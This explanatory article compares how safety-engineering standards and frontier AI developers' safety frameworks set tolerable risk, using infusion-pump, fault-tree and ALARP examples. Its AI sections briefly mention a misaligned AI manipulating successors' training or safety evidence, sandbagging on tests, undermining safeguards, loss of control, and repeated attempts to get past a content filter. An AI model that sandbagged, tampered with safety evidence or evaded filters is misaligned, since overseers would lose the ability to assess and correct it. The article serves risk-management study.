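# How safety-critical engineering firms and frontier AI developers decide what risk is acceptable

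## What accepting a risk means, and who does it

Accepting a risk means deciding that a product is safe enough to sell or keep in use, even though it could still hurt someone. Makers of cars, medical devices and industrial machinery make this decision under international standards, which prescribe the order of the work but leave most of the judgment to the company. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made comparable decisions since 2023 under policies they wrote themselves. In both cases, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable and then show that the product stays within that limit.

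### Hazard, risk and the word "safe"

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a short document known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards, so its definitions reappear, with small changes, in the standards for particular products.

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has put protective measures in place. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people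 accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Guide 51 treats "acceptable risk" as a synonym for tolerable risk.

An example from IEC's (2004) basic guide to functional safety shows how hazard, harm, risk and residual risk differ. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The blade is the hazard. The harm could be a bruise or an amputated hand. The risk depends on which injury is likely and how often someone lifts the cover, which might be many times a day or less than once a month. To reduce the risk, the maker fits an interlock that cuts power to the motor when the cover rises by 5 mm and brakes the blade to a stop within one second. But the interlock can fail. The residual risk combines the chance that it fails while a hand is under the cover with the injury that would follow, and someone has to decide whether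 operators should work with that risk.

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The wording has changed over the years, but the meaning mostly hasn't. ISO/IEC (1990) had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) treats "unacceptable", "not tolerable" and "unreasonable" as variants of one definition. Under any of them, a product can be safe and still injure people. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the public usually takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, but call this a misunderstanding because every product carries some risk. They advise standards writers to avoid the word where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

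"Risk" also has a broader meaning, which causes some confusion. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. A company using this definition can record a delayed product launch in the same risk register as a death. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI, on the grounds that protecting human life is the main objective there.

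### Three industries and their standards

Two of the three industries work to standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power before an electric motor overheats provides functional safety, whereas insulation that withstands the heat does not, although it protects against the same hazard.

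Car suppliers make the electronics behind a vehicle's steering, brakes and engine. A failed sensor or a software mistake can make the car steer or brake when nobody asked it to. The main standard is ISO 26262, which ISO adapted from the older industrial standard IEC 61508. The first edition, in 2011, applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the second edition, extends the scope to other series-production road vehicles except mopeds. The standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, so a fire counts only if such a malfunction started it. Its definition of harm is also narrower than Guide 51's. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that it means harm to people, so damage to the car itself is excluded. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals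 with systems that work as designed but are still not good enough, such as a fault-free camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian.

Medical device makers produce products such as implants, radiotherapy machines, diagnostic tests and software that counts as a device in its own right. These can hurt patients, operators and bystanders through radiation, electricity, moving parts, materials the body does not tolerate, or controls that people misread. The standard is ISO 14971, published as ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) and confirmed as current in March 2025. This standard puts more emphasis on benefit than the other two do. A device that carries a serious risk may still be worth using if it does enough for the patient's health, and the standard includes a benefit-risk analysis for such cases.

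Industrial automation firms sell the sensors, controllers and drives that run factories and process plants. They also sell safety systems that act when something goes wrong, for example by shutting down a chemical plant in an emergency. IEC lists many causes of dangerous failure in these systems, including random hardware faults, wrong specifications, software errors, human error and disturbances in the power supply. The systems are usually too complex to test every possible behaviour. The basic standard, IEC 61508, applies across industries. The 61508 Association, which takes part in revising it, lists IEC 61511 for the process industry and IEC 62061 for machinery among the related standards. The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. According to IEC, voting on the general part of the third edition closes on 13 November 2026. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association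 says it expects the new edition in early 2027.

### Whose judgement counts

None of this determines how much risk is too much. ISO 26262 aims at the absence of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as risk that is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues note in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies* that the standard does not explain what those concepts are, which leaves an engineer with little help in deciding whether to approve a braking system. They also doubt that people share a single view of which risks are acceptable. People accept a chance of injury in professional boxing that they would never accept on a bus, and they generally tolerate far more risk when they have chosen it. The researchers complain that functional safety standards give detailed guidance on avoiding unreasonable risk but little on avoiding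 unreasonable *judgements* of risk, which companies make under commercial pressure.

One option is to replace the moral question with a comparison. *Unreasonable risk* (2025), from the CCAM Taxonomy, a glossary for automated driving, calls the risk from an automated vehicle unreasonable if it is higher than that from a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. One can at least try to measure this, but the definition assumes that the present level of risk on the roads is acceptable.

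In practice the company decides what risk is acceptable. ISO says openly that a medical device manufacturer, as one stakeholder among several, judges whether the residual risks are acceptable. The manufacturer must set objective criteria, but ISO's standard does not specify the levels. The doctor then decides separately, outside the standard, whether to use the device on a particular patient. Car makers are in much the same position. An industry white paper on automated driving defined acceptable risk as risk that is acceptable to the developing company and also meets legal and social criteria. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that such definitions seem to give developers "an outsized vote". The objection seems fair, but it's hard to see who else could decide first, since the developer knows the product best and has to act before anyone outside can. Outsiders can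 demand certification beforehand and impose liability afterwards.

### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers train models that write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks for hundreds of millions of people. The harms that concern them most here are rare and very large. Someone might use a model to help build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or a model might act against its developer's intentions. Developers publish policies for managing these risks, often called "frontier safety frameworks".

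METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework within months. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's survey of these policies, counted twelve published by December 2025. The companies included Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere.

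This practice began voluntarily but has since entered the law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, developers who sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act commit to defining tiers of systemic risk. They must base these tiers on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself.

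Frontier AI developers also decide for themselves, with less outside guidance. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) that frameworks usually give the responsibility to a named executive or an internal committee. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether certain protective measures were sufficient.

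### The steps of the decision

Guide 51 contains a five-part procedure: identify the users, identify the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk, and reduce it if it is not tolerable. ISO 14971 adds a plan at the start, a review before the product goes on sale, and monitoring afterwards. The decision process below combines the two and allows for what AI developers do.

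1. Describe the product, its users and its intended use, along with the misuse that one can readily predict, and find the hazards.
2. Set the risk acceptance criterion, the rule for judging whether a risk is acceptable.
3. Decide how much protection is necessary. Engineers assign each safety function a grade, the safety integrity level (SIL) or its automotive counterpart, the ASIL; AI developers attach safeguards to levels of model capability.
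4. Estimate the risk with the protection in place and compare it with the criterion.
5. Decide whether to accept the residual risk, perhaps in view of the product's benefits or of what existing products and competitors already do.
6. Set out the argument and the evidence, often as a safety case, and obtain approval from someone with the authority to refuse it.
7. Watch the product after release, and reopen the decision when the facts change.

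The criterion comes early because a company that has already paid to develop a product and measured its risk will be tempted to set the limit just above the result. If the risk is still too high at the fourth step, the maker adds protection, estimates the risk again, and has to check that the added protection has not created a new hazard. Guide 51 ranks design changes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions.

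### How likely and how severe, or how capable

Engineers and AI developers differ most clearly in what they measure. Engineering standards direct the maker to assess how likely and how severe a harm would be, while AI frameworks mostly direct the developer to assess what the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, and concluded that the frameworks' thresholds are only implicitly connected to risk.

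Aviation has a limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This criterion is serious and fairly specific, but it includes no frequency or number of deaths. It is also unclear whether levels within one framework are comparable. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the fourth level for weapons and the fourth level for automated AI research represented the same amount of risk.

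The developers have reasons for working this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, points out that nuclear engineers can often draw on historical failure rates for components, while AI developers have little history to go on and depend heavily on expert opinion. A nuclear plant also has one clearly defined use, which a general-purpose model lacks. And aviation safety deals mainly with accidents, whereas AI frameworks have to reckon with people who *want* to cause harm. (IEC's 2004 guide put precautions against unauthorised persons outside IEC 61508 altogether.)

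The contrast is also only partial. Most frameworks have a second test, after the capability threshold, of whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Google DeepMind comes closer still to the engineers' question because it defines one of its weapons thresholds by the additional "expected harm at severe scale" that a model would cause, though it gives no figure.

In Guide 51's terms, a dangerous capability is a hazard, like a blade under a protective cover. To work out the risk, a developer would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would block them, how often the model would otherwise get them past an obstacle that would have stopped them, and how many people would be hurt as a result.

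## Describing the product and finding its hazards

Engineers write down what a product is and what it is for before they look for its hazards, because the description determines which hazards they will find. The three industries draw the boundary around the product in different places, but each produces a description that a team can work through from beginning to end. A general-purpose AI model has no such description, which explains much of the difference between engineers' methods and AI developers' methods.

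### Drawing the boundary

Under ISO 26262, the analysis covers an "item", a system or combination of systems that carries out a function of the vehicle. For example, electric power steering is an item, and the torque sensor is part of it. The item definition covers what the item does, its operating modes and conditions, its interfaces with the rest of the car, and what its designers assume about the systems it connects to. The analysts then consider how each function could go wrong in various driving situations, such as the steering turning the wheels by itself at motorway speed. At this stage they have to ignore any safety mechanisms inside the item. If they took into account a monitor that cuts power to a malfunctioning steering motor, the hazard would seem less serious, and the supplier could then develop the monitor itself to a low standard.

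IEC 61508 starts from the "equipment under control", the machine or plant that can cause harm. In a chemical works this might be a reactor with its pipes and pumps. The standard separates this equipment from the control system that runs it day to day, and separates both from the safety systems that act when something goes wrong. The hazard analysis covers the equipment and its control system, so engineers can see how much risk there would be without any safety system. They must consider faults and foreseeable misuse. The 2010 edition adds malicious or unauthorised action, which the IEC's 2004 guide had left out, and recommends a separate security analysis where an attack is foreseeable.

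For medical devices, ISO 14971 puts more weight on who uses the product and on whom. The intended use is what the device is for, according to the manufacturer's specifications and instructions. It typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the users, the place of use and how the device works. The manufacturer also has to document reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use it did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Such misuse can be deliberate without being malicious, as when a nurse silences an alarm that keeps going off for no reason.

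### An infusion pump, from intended use to harm

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a manufacturer designs one whose intended use is to give morphine to adults after surgery, on hospital wards, by nurses trained to operate it. The pump contains a drug library, a list of drugs with a maximum rate for each, and the nurse is supposed to select the drug before entering the rate. One foreseeable misuse is to skip the library on a busy night and type in the rate directly.

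ISO 14971 distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. The hazard here is morphine flowing at the wrong rate. The doctor has prescribed 2 mg per hour and the syringe contains 1 mg per ml, so the correct setting is 2 ml per hour. A nurse skips the drug library and types 2.0, but the decimal point does not register, and the pump starts at 20 ml per hour. Nobody is in danger until the nurse connects the line to the patient, who is then in a hazardous situation, receiving ten times the prescribed dose. If no one notices, the patient's breathing may slow or stop, and the harm is brain damage or death.

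The manufacturer records the whole chain because it can intervene at several points. The keypad could require the nurse to confirm an unusual rate, or the pump could require the nurse to select a drug before it starts. If both of those failed, a monitor on the patient's finger could sound an alarm.

### Four ways to search

That chain began with one imagined slip. Engineers have several methods for finding the others, and the methods differ mainly in where they start.

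A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which came out of the chemical industry, starts from the way the design is meant to work. A team takes one parameter at a time and combines it with a standard set of guide words to generate deviations. It then looks for causes and consequences, and decides whether the existing protection is sufficient. For the pump's flow, part of the worksheet might look like this:

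| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | Empty syringe | Untreated pain |
| More | Flow too fast | Missed decimal point | Breathing slows or stops |
| Less | Flow too slow | Leaking connection | Untreated pain |
| Reverse | Blood flows back into the line | Faulty valve | A clot blocks the line |
| As well as | Air enters with the drug | Badly filled line | An air bubble reaches the lungs |
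| Other than | A different drug flows | Wrong syringe | Depends on the drug; possibly death |

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each one, analysts list the ways it can fail, the causes, the effect on the whole device and the controls already in place. For example, the pump's pressure sensor, which detects a blocked line, might stick at a low reading. The pump would then keep pushing against the blockage without sounding an alarm. The patient would get no morphine for a while, then a large dose at once when the line cleared. FMEA is thorough about failures like this but weak on combinations, because it considers failures one at a time. It would also miss the skipped library unless the analysts treated the nurse's actions as parts of the system.

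A fault tree runs the other way, from an accident back to its causes. The best-known early example is the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. The analyst puts the unwanted "top event" at the head of the tree and joins the possible causes below it with AND and OR gates. (An event tree runs forward, from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safeguard.)

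For the pump, the top event could be a patient receiving ten times the prescribed rate. This happens if a nurse enters the wrong rate AND the library does not stop it, OR if the motor runs too fast AND a separate flow monitor misses it. Suppose, using invented figures, that nurses mistype the rate by a factor of ten in 1 infusion in 1,000 and skip the library in 1 in 50. If the two are independent, the probability of the first route is 1 in 50,000. If the motor runs too fast in 1 infusion in a million and the monitor misses 1 such case in 100, the probability of the second is 1 in 100 million. An OR gate adds the two, so the total is still about 1 in 50,000, and a better flow monitor would barely reduce it.

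Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent, but a nurse in a hurry is more likely both to mistype and to skip the library. If nurses skip it in one in five of the infusions where they mistype, the risk rises tenfold, to 1 in 5,000.

The fourth method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises the reasoning behind it: in complex systems with a lot of software, most accidents begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among components that each work as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. They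 examine how each command could be unsafe, and finally work out scenarios in which that would happen. ("Hazard" has a different meaning here: a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as the pump running at 20 ml per hour, rather than a source of harm.)

A command can be unsafe if it is missing, wrong, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for the wrong length of time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) splits these into a checklist of six. For the pump, one command is "stop the infusion", and failing to give it when a patient's breathing slows is unsafe. The pump measures flow but not breathing. The nurse checks once an hour and sees a normal display, because the pump is running as programmed. No part has failed, so an FMEA of the parts would not include this scenario. STPA exposes the missing feedback, and the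 remedy is a breathing monitor that can stop the pump.

STPA has a reputation for being laborious. Mylius disputes this, citing a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google concluded that knowing at the start about the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### How AI developers choose what to look for

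Frontier AI developers start with a few catastrophic outcomes and work out the specific ways a model could contribute to them, which they call threat models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

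Some of these threats have a fairly definite mechanism. A well-funded team developing new weapons could use a model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A misaligned system widely used inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Automated AI research is on the list partly because it could make all the other threats arrive sooner. Anthropic says automating energy, robotics or weapons development could also be dangerous, but for now it tests only for automated AI research because that is easier to assess.

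OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has four risk categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The categories match the four that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always consider, although the Code also requires them to search systematically for other risks.

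It is less clear how developers arrived at their lists. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that Google DeepMind attributed its choice of domains to "early research" and described no formal process. Meta came closest to engineering practice. It defined catastrophic outcomes, mapped the causal pathways to them, and kept the scenarios that were plausible, catastrophic, new and irreparable. xAI identified five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold substantial help, but did not combine the steps into scenarios. According to the same comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all left their specific methods and complete risk models out of their published frameworks. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed threat model for a biological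 weapon would help anyone who wanted to build one, but it also makes it very hard for outsiders to see what a developer has missed.

A threat model resembles one branch of a fault tree, because both start from an unacceptable outcome and work backwards. But the author of a fault tree tries to include every branch, while AI developers mostly rely on experts to suggest the important ones. Mylius found that the developers' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism.

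If some hazards could kill millions of people, it makes sense to study those closely before trying to list everything, as Mylius accepts. But the developer still has to pick the right ones, and a hazard that nobody can yet explain is less likely to be chosen. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a plausible causal pathway to severe harm before a risk can join the "tracked" categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) placed several worrying abilities in a separate research category while the company worked on threat models for them, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and the ability to undermine safeguards.

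Ziosi and colleagues point to another gap in developers' frameworks, which focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave but cover the tools it can use and the setting in which it runs less systematically. A pump manufacturer with the same focus would study morphine more systematically than the pump's keypad.

### No intended use to start from

The HAZOP worksheet works because the correct rate is known to be 2 ml per hour, so any other rate counts as a deviation. A general-purpose model has no comparable correct value. People use the same model to debug software, summarise contracts and ask about chest pain. A developer can forbid certain uses, but it cannot list the permitted ones in enough detail to analyse each of them.

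The boundary of the product is also unclear, because customers retrain models and connect them to other software, so a user can become a producer. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list the resulting dependencies or to say who is responsible at each interface. Developers publish documents called model cards and system cards, which describe some intended uses and limitations, but most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

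A developer could declare a narrow intended use and analyse only that. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an assessor preparing a safety case can exclude risks by choosing a context narrower than the real one. For a medical device, declaring an intended use does somewhat limit actual use, because the manufacturer designs the device for that purpose and trained staff operate it. A sentence in a model's documentation does much less to limit what millions of users type.

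Another difficulty is that an AI developer has to train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, whereas the pump's functions are in its specification before anyone builds it. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on the abilities that may appear in real use, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and equip them with tools. Campos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who assumes that a model can help with a biological weapon only through knowledge acquired in training. Once models can take in very long texts, a user can supply the missing knowledge, and the analyst has to revise the threat model.

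Engineers also cannot divide the model, a neural network, into parts with known functions, as FMEA requires. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast it with a power grid, where an assessor can diagram the generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Jackson and colleagues conclude that classical risk assessment, which assumes that analysts can specify most failure modes in advance, fits such systems poorly without substantial adaptation.

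Many of the worst outcomes don't involve a malfunction. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want, such as writing a working cyberattack for a criminal. They expect hazards of competence to cause the larger harms and consider them harder to predict.

Deliberate misuse also undermines the arithmetic of a fault tree. The nurse who skips the drug library isn't trying to hurt anyone, but an attacker may keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Suppose a filter blocks 99 out of 100 attempts to extract dangerous instructions from a model. Someone who tries once has a 1% chance of success, but over 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A skilled attacker would do better by learning from each refusal. Account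 bans and monitoring can reduce the number of attempts, but the analysis then has to include how the attacker responds to them. "Readily predictable human behaviour" describes a tired nurse reasonably well, but it fits an attacker much less well because the attacker is looking for whatever the analyst did not predict.

### Adapting hazard analysis to general-purpose models

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and propose sampling them systematically. They start with a taxonomy of a system's "aspects" in four categories. Three describe the system's capabilities, its knowledge of fields such as biology or computer security, and its affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act. The fourth covers the parts of the world where harm could occur. Each category divides into groups of aspects, then single aspects, then clusters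 of hazards, and finally individual hazards.

The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, holds the others fixed and considers which new harms become possible. Existing catalogues can supply ideas. For example, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques lists phishing. When considering the model's knowledge of psychology, the assessor could use that entry to imagine an AI system that writes deceptive messages tailored to each victim. The assessor considers competence, incompetence and how they combine, since a system that plans well but overlooks side effects may carry out an unsafe plan efficiently.

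This gives assessors something to work through in place of the missing intended use, but it does not produce a complete list of hazards. The upper levels of the taxonomy aim at broad coverage, while the individual hazards are only illustrations, and assessors have to add those that fit their system. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on the examples and that the method cannot fully deal with risks nobody has thought of. They deliberately chose breadth over a detailed study of any single threat. Their spreadsheet tool was still in initial user testing when they described it, so it is not yet clear how much it finds that a good expert workshop would miss.

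STPA avoids part of the difficulty because it can examine the system around a model, including filters, monitors, identity checks and the staff who can shut the model down. When Mylius applied it to a frontier AI deployment, he found human, organisational and technical causes of harm that an unstructured analysis might miss, though he acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found them too.

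*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses STPA to develop prompts for identifying how people could lose control of an AI system. The AI can be either the controller or the process being controlled. The prompts cover the controller's decision rules, its internal model of the process, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays between the two. The paper demonstrates the approach by analysing an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

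The researchers dealt only with a simple control structure during operation. They did not fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves, systems without a single controller, or systems in which people and AI share control. These omissions are serious because automated AI research, one of the main threats on the developers' lists, could involve all four. The researchers also leave open whether their approach would work for AI that matches or surpasses general human intelligence.

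Because STPA consists of many small, similar questions, language models can do some of the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they were effective at working through the six-part checklist. But using them also introduces hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an AI-based analysis tool and identified hazards including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

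To find hazards that no existing list includes, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without restricting themselves to known categories of risk. The developer would begin with the risks in the literature and exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Red teams inside and outside the company would then search for new risks, and any serious discovery would lead to a new threat model. Using both methods is sensible because a taxonomy can give a misleading impression of completeness, a warning that Ziosi and colleagues repeat. But Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers often cannot tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. Failing to find a hazard is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent.

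## Setting the limit on tolerable risk

After listing a product's hazards, a company needs a rule for deciding how much risk is too much. The simplest rule is a numerical limit, such as the highest yearly chance of death that anyone should face because of the product. Regulators and engineers have set such limits for factories, nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, usually based on the risks people already live with. The main standards for cars and medical devices contain no such limit. AI developers and lawmakers have mostly specified how severe a harm must be to concern them, but not how unlikely it must be to be acceptable.

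### Britain's three regions of risk

The best-known numerical scheme comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, and it grew out of an argument about nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the public should have an account of such risks. HSE responded in February 1988 with a document that compared nuclear risks with others and described how the industry controlled them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, extended the approach to hazards of every kind. It divides risk into three regions:

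| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
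| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

The lowest boundary, an extra 1 in a million chance of dying each year, is the easiest to defend. It adds almost nothing to a person's annual chance of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, and people accept about that much risk from electricity. The limit for workers has a weaker basis. HSE derived it from the activities that are hardest to control, in line with international agreements, and set a limit ten times stricter for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit.

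These upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. HSE calls its figures guidelines and warns against applying them rigidly.

HSE's scheme combines three principles that work badly alone. A fixed limit protects every individual, but it can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids this, but sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology ignores cost, and HSE gives the example of furniture makers having to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. The scheme therefore sets a fixed upper limit on risk, relies mainly on costs and benefits below it, and expects good practice throughout.

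Regulators can't measure a yearly chance of death directly, so they often convert the limit into something they can measure. Radiation workers in Britain have a dose limit of 20 millisieverts a year. The University of Glasgow explains in its radiation guidance that someone who received this dose every year would not exceed the 1 in 1,000 risk until retirement age, and would face an average yearly risk of about 1 in 1,300 over a working life. The dose is a proxy for risk, much as a model's capability is in AI developers' policies, but unlike AI developers, regulators derived their limit from a stated risk.

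Limits on individual risk can also be met where a single accident could kill thousands of people. If 10,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in a million chance of dying in an explosion there, each person's risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, but a single explosion could kill all 10,000. HSE therefore proposes a separate limit on societal risk for major industrial sites. The estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

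### What "reasonably practicable" costs

In the middle region, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a death in a Welsh coal mine. The court held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer therefore can't refuse a precaution just because the burden slightly outweighs the benefit.

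Suppose 20 people work near a reactor, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it in a given year. A new relief valve would halve the risk and last for 20 years. On average, it would prevent 20 × 1/20,000 × 20 = 0.02 deaths over that time. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the valve's benefit would be worth about £20,000, ignoring injuries, damage and inflation.

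If the valve costs £15,000, the operator must fit it. At £50,000 it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the cost is only two and a half times the benefit, which is probably not gross disproportion. At £1 million the cost is fifty times the benefit, and the operator could reasonably refuse. No fixed multiple defines gross disproportion. In evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested a multiple of up to 3 for workers, and between 2 and 10 for the public depending on how high the risk was. With a multiple of 3, the operator would have to spend up to £60,000.

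The £1 million comes from the figure Britain's transport department used to appraise new roads. HSE says it is not the value of any real person's life, and considers higher values appropriate for risks that people particularly dread. For everyday hazards, employers mostly follow established good practice instead of doing the calculation.

### Numbers for railways and aircraft

Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule in European railway engineering, bases the limit on the death rate of the safest age group. In developed countries this is children between 5 and 15, whose yearly risk of death the rule sets at 2 in 10,000. A new transport system must not noticeably increase that risk. Engineers interpret this as an increase of at most 5%, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. The usual justification is that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems, so each can contribute a twentieth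 of the total risk. The limit is stricter for accidents that could kill more than about 100 people.

The rule has the advantage that nobody chooses the starting point to suit a particular railway. But children's death rates in western Europe are now well below 2 in 10,000, so using current figures would make the limit stricter. The 5% is also a matter of judgment, though it is a sensible choice.

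Aviation regulators derived their limit from accident records. Ziosi and colleagues report that US guidance allows a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. When regulators developed this approach, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

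The figure therefore applies to one kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Its unit also matters. If an AI developer limited the probability of serious harm to one in a billion per answer, and its model gave a billion answers a day, the limit would permit an average of one serious harm a day. A yearly limit for the whole service would avoid this, but the permitted probability per answer would then have to fall as the number of answers grew.

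### Standards without a number

ISO 14971, the medical device standard, lets the manufacturer set the limit. Top management must write a policy for setting acceptability criteria, taking into account regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the concerns of those affected. The criteria for each device then go into its risk management plan, and they must cover harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

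The maker of a morphine pump might require that tenfold overdoses occur in fewer than 1 in 10 million infusions. A competitor could choose 1 in a million, and both could comply with the standard if they justified their choices. Regulators narrow this freedom somewhat. European Union law requires device makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, which seems to leave less room than ALARP for arguing that a safety measure costs too much.

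Under ISO 26262, a car supplier doesn't choose a tolerable chance of death either. Analysts rate each hazardous event for severity, for how often the driving situation occurs, and for how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. They then use a table to convert these ratings into a required level of protection. The table reflects a judgement about how much rarity makes up for severity, but the standard doesn't express that judgement as a tolerated number of deaths. The standard also contains target rates for random hardware failures, but these don't cover software mistakes or how often a failure injures someone.

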